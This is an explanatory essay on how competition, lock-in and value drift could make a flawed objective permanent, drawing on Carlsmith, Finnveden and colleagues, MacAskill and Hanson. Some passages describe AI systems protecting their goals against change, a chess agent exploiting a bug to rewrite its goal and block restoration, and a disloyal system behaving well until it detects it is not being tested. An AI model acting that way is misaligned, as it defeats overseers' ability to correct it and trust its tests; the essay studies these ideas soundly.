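Carlsmith thinks that competition between values would still be a problem even if AI systems faithfully served their owners, because some owners' values may be better suited to winning than others. Competition acts as an optimiser whose objective is survival and growth. Suppose one group makes up 1% of a population and grows 1% faster per generation than everyone else. If nothing interferes, it will be half the population after about 460 generations and 99% after about 920, even if nobody wants that outcome. Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) warned that evolution left to itself could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating everything that people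 care about.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies could bring more people to fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

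An evolutionary future could become permanent if technology stopped advancing, because the practices that gave an advantage at that point might keep giving one indefinitely. Competition could also change what people, or their successors, value. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy and modify themselves to become better workers. They might eventually lose any trait that did not help them compete, perhaps including consciousness.

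Societies today still seem free to resist competitive pressure. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks looser rules would make those countries more competitive. Constitutions and religions also preserve choices people made centuries ago. Assadi suggests that this freedom may be temporary. People today live far above subsistence, but population growth could use up that surplus if economic growth reached a limit. Technology has also been changing too fast for any one set of institutions to become dominant, and a slowdown would give selection time to favour the most competitive ones.

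Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that win competitions but lead somewhere undesirable.
- Strong coordination between separate powers could do the same. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s without any outside authority. They limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. Governments also cooperated to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is the kind of success that Clarke's list of precedents lacks.
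- A strong defensive advantage would let groups ignore their rivals, as hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could before farmers had ships capable of reaching them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a defensive advantage, its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 70%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 60%, and the chance of no defensive advantage without either at 50%, which gives a minimum of 21%. Assadi does not defend particular numbers, but argues that only someone very confident about these conditions can dismiss the possibility. Someone could have that confidence overall without being very confident in any one condition. If each had a 78% chance of arising where the others had failed, the minimum would be about 1%. The true figure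 could still be higher, because a world government might exist and fail to use its power well.

An evolutionary future need not be bad. Farming made many early farmers worse off, but it also led to a world in which most people are richer, healthier and longer-lived than almost all of their ancestors. Assadi sees cause for concern because fitness and goodness are different properties and are therefore unlikely to match perfectly. That argument does not establish how much value the mismatch would destroy.

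### Whether good values can compete

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often conflate when they discuss competition. In an arms race, all sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so all would gain from an enforceable agreement. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help with such cases.

Coordination offers much less help if good values are a handicap. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is roughly that good values are not a handicap, because people who hold them can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. Someone who wants to spread happiness and someone who wants to make paperclips both need resources, so they can behave identically until they use them.

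Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust-like" value system whose only aim is to expand and consume as fast as possible. Locusts would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse, and might fall behind. The locusts would have no interest in an agreement to avoid this waste, because they do not regard it as waste. Good people may also be handicapped in more familiar ways, by refusing to lie or cause suffering, or by taking time to reflect while their rivals act.

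Few people start out with locust-like values, but selection could gradually produce such values. Wealth and power are useful for almost any purpose, and people who come to want them for their own sake may gain an advantage over those who stop when they have enough. This resembles value capture, except that the simplified goal spreads through competition rather than persuasion.

Carlsmith allows that a locust world could have some value, because its inhabitants would need intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with intelligence. But he thinks unconstrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures would require constraining it a good deal. A commenter on the talk was less worried, and thought it about 80% likely that defenders would have the advantage in space. On that view, leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's expected value by around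 20%.

### How rivalry removes bad proxies

Competition also eliminates bad proxies. Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. A company that keeps rewarding useless work loses money and must change its methods or go bankrupt. John and colleagues describe this as a cascade. A sales team may pursue a target for phone calls, its department one for revenue, and the company one for profit. If too many calls produce no sales, profit falls, and managers have a strong reason to correct the phone-call target. John and colleagues suggest that proxy failure is worse where this pressure is missing, as in Soviet planning.

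Competitive pressure, however, protects only the top-level proxy, which is profit. Companies lose ground to competitors when they waste money, but not when they pollute other people's air or sell them something addictive. Profit is a faulty proxy where those harms are concerned, and somebody outside the market has to correct it, for example with a tax on carbon emissions. Governments have sometimes done this well. Although drug companies have repeatedly found ways around regulation and regulators have had to respond each time, medicines are far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

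Competition can preserve a proxy even when its users recognise that it is bad. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. A company such as Lincoln Electric gains on its rivals when it abandons a wasteful pay scheme, but a university that abandons inflated grades loses ground. Competition therefore removes or entrenches a bad proxy depending on whether an institution gains or loses by giving it up.

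This complicates the case for a world government, which could forbid the contests that reward locust-like behaviour but would have no rivals to reveal its errors. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in their commentary on John and colleagues' article, likewise warn that reliance on a single global proxy could lead to catastrophic failure. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning about the extreme case, that the rulers of a global totalitarian state would have no outside world for comparison and so would never see for themselves that people could live better.

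## What could make a flawed objective permanent

QWERTY has been the standard keyboard layout for about 130 years, and governments have tracked GDP for about 90. People could still replace either within a generation if enough of them wanted to. Anyone who thinks a flawed objective could last as long as civilisation has to explain what would be different about the future.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed explanation of how a flawed objective could become permanent. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

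### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities have a real chance afterwards. Suppose five ideologies each have a 20% chance of dominating the far future, and a war leaves one with a 96% chance and the others with 1% each. The war is then a lock-in event, even if that ideology takes another century to gain control. These are the probabilities an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations, so a society could be locked in without knowing it.

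Global value lock-in is the kind of lock-in that matters most for a flawed objective. It occurs when powerful actors, who could previously have ended up with any of many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for lock-in that eventually ends, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

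They considered an earlier definition of lock-in by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. They object that someone has to specify who would make the change and what options they would have, which is hard if designers have built the rulers not to want change. Their own definition also has a drawback, because it treats a rash decision to fix today's best guess the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

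In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls their definition of "lock-in" the best he knows, but he finds the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can escape. He worries most about rulers who could change course but never choose to. The term also suggests that society stops changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, its system of government might change many times, yet it could still matter a great deal which country had won.

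He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. This differs only in degree from the weaker path dependence of keyboards and coal wagons, according to how long the effects last and how much they matter.

### Storing a goal without loss

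The first step in the argument is to preserve a detailed description of the institution's purpose. Writing does this badly. The Bible, for example, contains too little information for anybody to work out what its writers would have thought about new technologies. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing entire minds instead, such as digital copies of human brains, if that becomes possible, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, the institution could start up the stored mind and ask it.

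Digital storage can also correct its own errors. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular digit wrong between checks. If the computer always restores the digit that most copies agree on, it makes a mistake only when two copies fail together, which happens about three times in a trillion. With five copies, this falls to about one in 100,000 trillion. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would also keep them in many places, so that no single earthquake or meteor could destroy them all.

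But such a system corrects only departures from the original, so it preserves any mistakes the original contains. If the founders tell an institution to maximise happiness and forget about beauty, every copy leaves out beauty, and comparing the copies will never reveal the omission. Better storage makes the mistake last longer. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a similar point about governments that rely on AI. Any written account of people's values is incomplete, and it may outlast the moral understanding that would have corrected it.

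A stored mind would reduce this problem, because it could recognise that something mattered even if the founders forgot to mention it. But it would also share their blind spots. A mind saved from a slave-owning society might judge later dilemmas with subtlety and still see nothing wrong with slavery.

### An institution that keeps to its goal

The next step is to build AI systems that act on the stored goal. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but they think lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and they would not need to compete with less trustworthy ones, because a dominant institution could ban those. The founders could therefore use slow and expensive methods. The match between the systems' values and the founders' could also be imperfect, provided it was better than the founders could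 expect from many generations of human successors. If people never solve even this version, Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result is a world run by AI systems with goals nobody intended, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

A system that starts with the right goal could still change. It has to keep learning about the world, and its values may not be separate from the rest of its thinking, just as a person's are not. The meaning of a concept such as "democracy" might shift as it learned more. Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards:

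- The institution regularly resets its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state.
- When a decision is important, it starts several fresh copies of the original system, gives them the evidence in different orders and has them discuss the answer.
- Systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot, and can stop them from doing anything catastrophic.
- Many systems with slightly different experiences judge the same question, and the majority decides.

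Majority voting is very effective against random change. If 11 systems each had a one-in-ten chance of drifting for unrelated reasons, a majority would drift in only about one in 3,400 cases. Voting fails if one persuasive argument affects all the systems in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and even technological progress so that no situation arose that its founders had not considered.

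Tests can also miss disloyalty. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw something its testers could not have produced, such as the factors of an enormous number, and take this as proof that it was not being tested. To catch this, supervisors would have to inspect the system's internal workings or watch it closely whenever such an input appeared. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to remove, but they do not claim to have identified every possible source.

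### Keeping out disruption

The last step assumes an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power. Natural disasters would be a modest threat to it. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural risks have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse with no recovery. At that rate, an institution as fragile as humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But AI systems do not catch diseases, and with nuclear power they could keep running while dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano blocked sunlight.

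Opponents could not weaken the institution by striking or deserting, because AI systems would do all its essential work. It could also assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour on one estimate, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. If the price of computing fell sixfold per decade, the slow end of the historical range, the annual cost would be about $2,400 after two decades. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such extreme surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

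They are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They are less sure about trillions of years, which would require space travel and might bring contact with alien civilisations. They think there is at least a 20% chance that a society that stable is feasible. Their main uncertainty about human opponents is cybersecurity, since a hack might spread further in a world with one centre of power than in a divided one.

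### Why an agent would protect its goal

All of these safeguards depend on somebody wanting to keep the goal fixed. An AI system might protect its goal without them. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent system would do this, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still pursuing it.

Suppose an AI system runs the imaginary country from the first section and evaluates outcomes only by GDP. If it keeps this goal, it will choose the building boom, with a GDP of 150 and a true value of 40. If it adopts true value as its goal, it will choose the slower life, with a GDP of 120 and a true value of 90. Because the system evaluates the change of goal by GDP too, it counts the change as a loss of 30 and keeps its current goal, even though changing would more than double true value.

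Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a formal version of this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes. The agent leaves its goal effectively unchanged if it foresees how a new goal would change its later behaviour and judges that future by its present goal. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown only that one of the agent's best policies leaves the goal alone, and Everitt and colleagues proved that all of them do.

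The argument fails if the agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have at the time. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that uses a bug in its text interface to give itself a new goal, one that awards the maximum score whatever happens. It then only has to make sure that nobody restores the old goal. Such an agent abandons its flawed objective, but it has the same reason to protect the empty one that replaces it.

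Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They argue that an agent which drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will forget about the wall overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal, and she decides not to press it. She does nothing wrong on the second day, because she no longer wants a blue wall. But on the first day she does want one, and she knowingly ensures that the wall won't be finished. The critic considers this a plain failure of rationality.

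The long-run future depends more on which kind of agent people build than on which side is right about the word "rational". In the same discussion, one of the paper's defenders accepted that future AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons, such as resembling humans in this respect. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that present systems fit the theorem. Language models learn their values from texts by people who disagree with one another, and no single utility function can summarise those values. The theorem does not cover a system with many conflicting values, which might allow some of them to change or might protect all of them.

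### Other ways for the future to settle

Besides a single AI-run institution, MacAskill discusses several mechanisms that would give people alive during the transition to AGI much more control over what comes later. One is immortality. Leaders have always died and left power to successors with different views, but a digital mind would not age and could copy itself. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

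Mortal rulers could make their objectives outlast them by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship would not need secret police if all its citizens had been designed to love it. Even without a dictator, choosing preferences this way could remove a source of moral progress, if that progress depends on new generations growing up with views their parents would not have chosen.

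People might also modify their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of their faith that no evidence could change their mind, and social pressure could lead others to make similar changes. Some preferences would be self-protecting, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep that wish. Such changes would make value capture much harder to reverse, because someone who had come to care only about a ranking could no longer be talked out of it if they had made that concern unshakeable.

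MacAskill's remaining mechanisms would remove the disturbances that have upset long-term plans in the past:

- At technological maturity, people would have invented every major technology, so no new invention could upset the balance of power.
- If power became concentrated in one government or a small group, it would face no rivals. A dictator might also never have to hear an opposing argument.
- If defence became much easier than attack, whoever held territory could keep it. This might be true of star systems, in which case the first division of space could last indefinitely.

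*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the second of these reasons could make a world government's constitution last for an extremely long time. The third mechanism can operate without a world government and without anyone intending a permanent result. A country might win a race for star systems because it had pursued growth at the expense of everything else, then keep the territory and continue to pursue growth in the same way.

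### From ten years to forever

Nobody would need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their power for just 10 years. They use that time to find ways of staying in power for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The values involved can also become more rigid. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he adds that a group might begin by protecting only its own position and fix particular laws or values later, without a grand plan. The same process could extend a short pause for reflection into a longer one.

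If the periods kept doubling, 17 of them would add up to more than a million years. But if each extension had a 90% chance of success, the leaders would have only about a 17% chance of completing all 17. If the chance of failure instead started at 10% and halved with every extension, they would have about an 81% chance of continuing indefinitely. To reach escape velocity, the leaders therefore have to keep getting better at holding on to power, as well as holding it for longer each time.

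MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. His estimate would then fit a one-in-three chance that this century settles which it will be and a two-in-three chance that it changes nothing. It would also fit a century that is certain to shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21, in either direction. He thinks most of the reduction will come from something other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. The one-third figure is his own judgement, and he shows no calculation behind it.

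The estimate depends partly on when AGI arrives. In August 2025 MacAskill cited a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some forecasts from late 2026 are much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The biggest reason given was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

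Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050. That survey came before METR's estimate. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, superforecasters by more. This is a reason to give the earlier dates more weight. But AI that automates office work would still fall short of the AGI in Finnveden and colleagues' argument, and they expect that stable institutions might take more time to develop after AGI.

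### Past regimes did not last

Human history contains many attempts to fix values in place and no permanent successes. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the causes of past instability might not operate in future:

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government |
| Ageing and succession | Soviet and Chinese communism changed when leaders died | Longer lives, or AI systems that do not age |
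| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, or one overwhelmingly dominant power |
| Revolt from within | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | AI soldiers and police that share the regime's goals |

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. The comparison shows that a turbulent past could still be followed by a settled future, but it doesn't show that history has anything like the friction that stops the wheel.

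Removing one cause of instability may also achieve little while the others remain. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Suppose four independent causes each brought down a regime once a century on average. Regimes would then last 25 years on average, and removing three of the causes would extend that only to 100 years. To last millions of years, a regime would have to remove nearly all of them.

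However, values can outlast regimes. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites historical research that traces present differences in values to events caused by institutions that vanished long ago. A government's collapse is therefore weak evidence that the objectives it promoted have disappeared. But these differences have lasted for centuries at most, a tiny part of the period that Finnveden and colleagues consider.

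### Whether the effects wash out

Even a large change might leave no predictable trace in the distant future. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably believe that anything they do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. An action can make a difference that far ahead only through an unbroken chain of causes. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is below one in 10^1,000,000. He also considers a case he regards as generous to his opponents, in which people have locked in good values and the chance of extinction or any other break is only 1% per million years. The chain would still have only a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

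The result depends heavily on that rate. If the risk were one in 100,000 per million years, the chain would have a 99% chance of lasting. Finnveden and colleagues think error correction and loyal AI systems could make the risk extremely low. Schwitzgebel suspects that a system rigid enough to preserve its values would cope badly with unexpected problems. He also thinks creative, intelligent descendants would be unlikely to stay bound to their ancestors' values. No institution has existed long enough for anyone to test either view.

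His other arguments depend less on the rate. One is that people are clueless about which present actions would turn out well over a billion years, because an equally plausible story supports the opposite conclusion. But an outcome can last even if people can't foresee it. A power struggle in 2150 might fix a terrible objective in place for a billion years, even if nobody alive today could tell which of their actions had made that more likely. The wash-out argument therefore counts more against plans for improving the far future than against the claim that a flawed objective could become permanent.

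MacAskill's own reply is to people who think extinction is the one event with predictable lasting effects. He thinks it more than 50% likely that another species on Earth would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no species did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly affect which civilisation lives here rather than whether one does. Anyone who still thinks prevention worthwhile is judging that one far-future civilisation would be better than another. This is a good reply to people who make an exception for extinction, but not to Schwitzgebel, who is just as doubtful that people can predict the effects of preventing it.

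### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible but don't claim that it is likely. They accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution with unchangeable goals, and they consider agreement between rival powers a bigger obstacle than cost. Whether stability would be good is a separate question.

There are several reasons to expect some form of lock-in eventually. Some past rulers wanted lasting influence, and even people who were unsure of their values might want to rule out certain disasters forever. Lock-in would also become more likely over time. If a society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it would never leave, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. Values might even become stable without much effort if people stopped ageing, no major new technologies were left to develop, and AI systems could serve any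 goal cheaply and equally well.

It is also unclear how many different values could become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that all institutions that took philosophy seriously would end up behaving in very similar ways, wherever they started. This might happen if there are moral facts to discover. In that case, an institution that began by maximising GDP would correct itself as it reflected, although institutions could also converge on a shared mistake. Institutions that refused to investigate certain questions would be exceptions. Even incoherent values could last if their guardians prevented philosophical progress, so a flawed objective would be most likely to become permanent if its guardians stopped people from asking whether it was flawed.

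## Value drift and the case for fixing values

Letting people keep questioning and changing their values can stop a flawed objective from becoming permanent, but it also leaves room for new mistakes. Values can drift away from what matters, or somebody can push them away from it. If the United States Constitution had made every value of its time unchangeable, slavery would still be legal there. But a future majority could bring slavery back if Americans today protected nothing from change.

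Deciding whether to fix values would be easier if people could tell value drift from moral progress. The difference is whether the change was a response to better reasons or evidence, but people whose values have changed usually think they had good reasons.

### Telling drift from progress

The usual evidence for moral progress is that many societies have abolished slavery, extended the vote and stopped burning heretics. These changes are great improvements by present standards, but they also produced those standards.

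Suppose a society's values drift at random, so that the expected squared distance between its values at two dates grows by 1 for every century between them. Its historians will find that their own values are, on average, at a squared distance of 10 from those of a thousand years ago, 5 from those of five hundred years ago and 1 from those of a century ago. To them, the society will seem to have been moving towards their own views all along, although nothing was guiding it. Historians a thousand years later will see a similar movement towards quite different views.

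An improvement may not be progress. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) give the example of an architect who changes the design of a house at random and happens to make it better. They say he has not made progress in designing the house.

One test that relies less on present values is whether a change removed a contradiction. Some people declared that all men are created equal while keeping slaves, and abolition brought their conduct into line with that principle. But they could also have removed the contradiction by dropping the principle, so the test still requires a judgement about whether to change the conduct or the principle.

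Another test is whether changes last. If societies that adopt democracy or reject the worst forms of racism rarely go back, their values are not changing at random. The recent record is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress cites both the victories of civil rights movements and an illiberal populism that is destabilising democracy. Even a lasting trend might come from wealth or military advantage rather than moral reasons.

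The economist Robin Hanson suspects that wealth drives moral change more than reasons do. In *Testing Moral Progress*, he points out that a rational learner's expectations should move unpredictably, because anyone who could foresee where the evidence would lead should already have changed their beliefs to match. Yet recent moral change mostly follows steady trends, and one of the two main ways in which national values differ is strongly correlated with national wealth. But moral opinion would probably move predictably even in a society that was learning. A sound argument against slavery, for example, might take a century to persuade people who profit from it, and opinion would move steadily in one direction throughout.

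### Judging a change by how it happened

If nobody can judge neutrally the values people end up with, it may be easier to judge how those values came about. One proposal from AI safety research is to judge whether a change in values is legitimate by the process that produced it. The criteria are how far people directed the change themselves and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

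Three hypothetical people come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel finds it dull but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens closely for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches whatever a recommendation algorithm offers, which includes a lot of jazz, and is obsessed within weeks. Daniel's change of taste seems legitimate and Elsa's does not. Finley's is harder to classify, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company built the algorithm mainly to make money, and compulsive viewing is hard to stop.

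This standard counts against freezing values as well as manipulation. A government that prevented its citizens from ever becoming like Daniel would wrong them too. Less drastic arrangements can have a similar effect. A recruiter who meets an unusual candidate may realise that the firm's criteria left something out. If the firm replaces the recruiter with an AI system that applies the written criteria more consistently, the firm may never discover the omission.

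The standard can also forbid changes that most people would welcome. Suppose pressing a button would make everyone in the world peaceful. The standard forbids pressing it, even if everyone would be glad afterwards, because the change would bypass their judgement. Defenders accept this result because they think a general permission to rewrite other people's values would be far more dangerous.

A bigger difficulty for the long run is that every step can be legitimate and the result still terrible. Suppose people learn to edit their own personalities and choose to feel less anxious. This makes them slightly more impulsive, so they take less care over the next edit, and their children take even less. Each generation chooses freely and could stop. After a hundred edits, their descendants might have values that the first generation would have found appalling.

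It is also puzzling how anyone can direct a change in their own values. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) presents a dilemma. If the new values continue the old ones, the person is only working out what they already cared about. If they don't, the change does not seem to be the person's own doing. Callard answers that people can act on a partial grasp of a value they can't yet fully appreciate, as Daniel does.

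A more basic objection is that nobody should want their deepest values to change. On this view, a person's final values are by definition the ones they would not want to lose. If someone thinks that opinions about how to organise society should change over time, their final value is that these opinions change in the right way, and they would want to keep that value. They do not value any particular arrangement of society for its own sake.

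This is hard to fault as a point about definitions, but it supports less than it seems to. The AI system in the last section that judged everything by GDP was also disposed to keep its goal, and the goal was still a bad one. People also cannot reliably list their final values, so making today's list permanent would fix a proxy. If the objection is right, it may be safest to fix a way of changing values rather than the values people hold now.

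### When freezing beats wandering

A simple model shows what the choice between fixing values and letting them drift depends on. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration. A society's values are a point on a line, and the values it ought to have are at zero. Random influences move the point, adding σ² to its expected squared error each century. Argument and experience pull it back towards zero at a rate k, so it returns faster the further it has strayed.

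Expected squared error therefore changes by σ² − 2k × (squared error) per century. It stops changing when the two terms balance, at σ²/2k. Freezing the values at a distance d from zero gives a squared error of d² forever, so freezing is better in the long run only if d² is less than σ²/2k. With σ² = 1, the results are:

| Pull towards the target (k) | Long-run squared error if values stay open | Freezing is better only if d is below |
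|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose today's error is 2, so freezing values would give a squared error of 4. If values were left open, the squared error would eventually rise to 5 with the weak pull. With the strong pull it would fall to 1, and half of that drop would come within about 70 years. With no pull, the error of open values would grow without limit, so freezing would eventually be better whatever today's error was.

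Nobody knows d. People who measure it by their own values will always get zero, as slave-owners would have done. A more modest assumption is that the present is a typical moment in a long-running process. The expected value of d² is then σ²/2k, so freezing values gains nothing on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, freezing would do better about 68% of the time, but losses in the other cases would cancel the gain. Someone who wants to freeze present values therefore needs a reason to think they are better than usual.

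Some forces, such as an industry that profits from addiction, can also push values steadily in the wrong direction. A push of half a unit per century would raise the long-run squared error from 5 to 30 with the weak pull, but only from 1 to 2 with the strong one. So a society that can make its members better at noticing and correcting mistakes may gain more from doing so than from fixing its values where they are.

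### Hanson's warning about cultural drift

Hanson believes that modern culture has lost much of what used to keep it adaptive. In *Our Big Oops*, he starts from the idea that humans owe their success to cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's habits and groups with useful habits outlast groups without them. This works only if cultures vary enough, and selection between them is strong enough, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and with their own drift.

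By his account, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures existed three hundred years ago. They changed slowly, and war, famine and disease soon eliminated any that went wrong. A few hundred national cultures replaced them, followed by a single global elite culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of wealth and peace, while activists promote large changes for reasons unrelated to survival. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years. Technology and business practices still evolve well because one firm can try something new by itself, but one family has a much harder time departing from shared norms about status or marriage.

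Hanson's clearest example of the damage is falling fertility. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling every 20 years and would come to dominate within a few centuries. At that rate, a group grows 32-fold in one century and almost 33,000-fold in three.

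A sympathetic essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, doubts that anyone can extend these trends so far into the future. United Nations projections have the population peaking around 2080, but no one knows how it will change over the following two centuries. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says that his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing innovators, but doubts that it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks remain. Most of the forecasts in the last section, including the more cautious ones, put its arrival well within that time. But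 AI would not by itself restore selection between cultures.

*Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument* questions whether drift is a problem from any neutral point of view. It argues that if Amish culture replaces liberal culture because it is better at surviving, cultural evolution is working normally. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their own culture that would be lost if it were replaced, just as Romans who loved their culture had reason to resist the rise of a Christian one. He added that the fall of such a global culture would probably cause widespread destruction. The first part of his reply relies on what people inside a culture value, so it does not show that drift is a problem from a neutral point of view.

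Hanson also judges a change by whether it helps a culture survive, whereas the question here is whether people had good reasons for it. If women have fewer children because they have won more control over their lives, the change may be bad for the culture's survival and still be moral progress. Hanson replies that a lineage that dies out cannot achieve any of its other goals. This is a good reason to keep a culture viable, but not to maximise its fitness, because that would make survival another proxy for value.

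Even if he is right about the danger, his argument does not support freezing present values, since he thinks many of them are already harmful. He would rather restore variety and selection, or replace the whole process with something else. He mentions several ways to restore them, including splitting the world into insular groups and reviving poverty, war and disease. He admits that these measures would do severe harm and might still not work.

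### The case for locking something in

The strongest argument for fixing some values is that leaving them open does not guarantee they will stay open. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them that lasted from 1209 to 1229 and killed about 200,000 people. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but not because anyone had refuted it.

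Liberal democracy could end in a similar way. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. For example, people might want to make basic human rights permanent. Some permanent protection may even be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values.

The model above leaves out this danger. The society with a strong pull and an error of 2 would do better to stay open if nobody interfered. But suppose a hostile group might seize power and freeze values at a distance of 5, for a squared error of 25. If the chance of that is more than one in eight, freezing values at today's error is better.

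MacAskill writes that not locking in one's values "might seem morally reckless" to someone who fears that fascists could one day take over. But he adds that a fascist could say the same about losing power to communists or liberal democrats. The argument gives every faction a reason to lock in its values first, whether or not those values are good. It is therefore a much more persuasive case for protections that many factions could accept than for one faction's whole programme.

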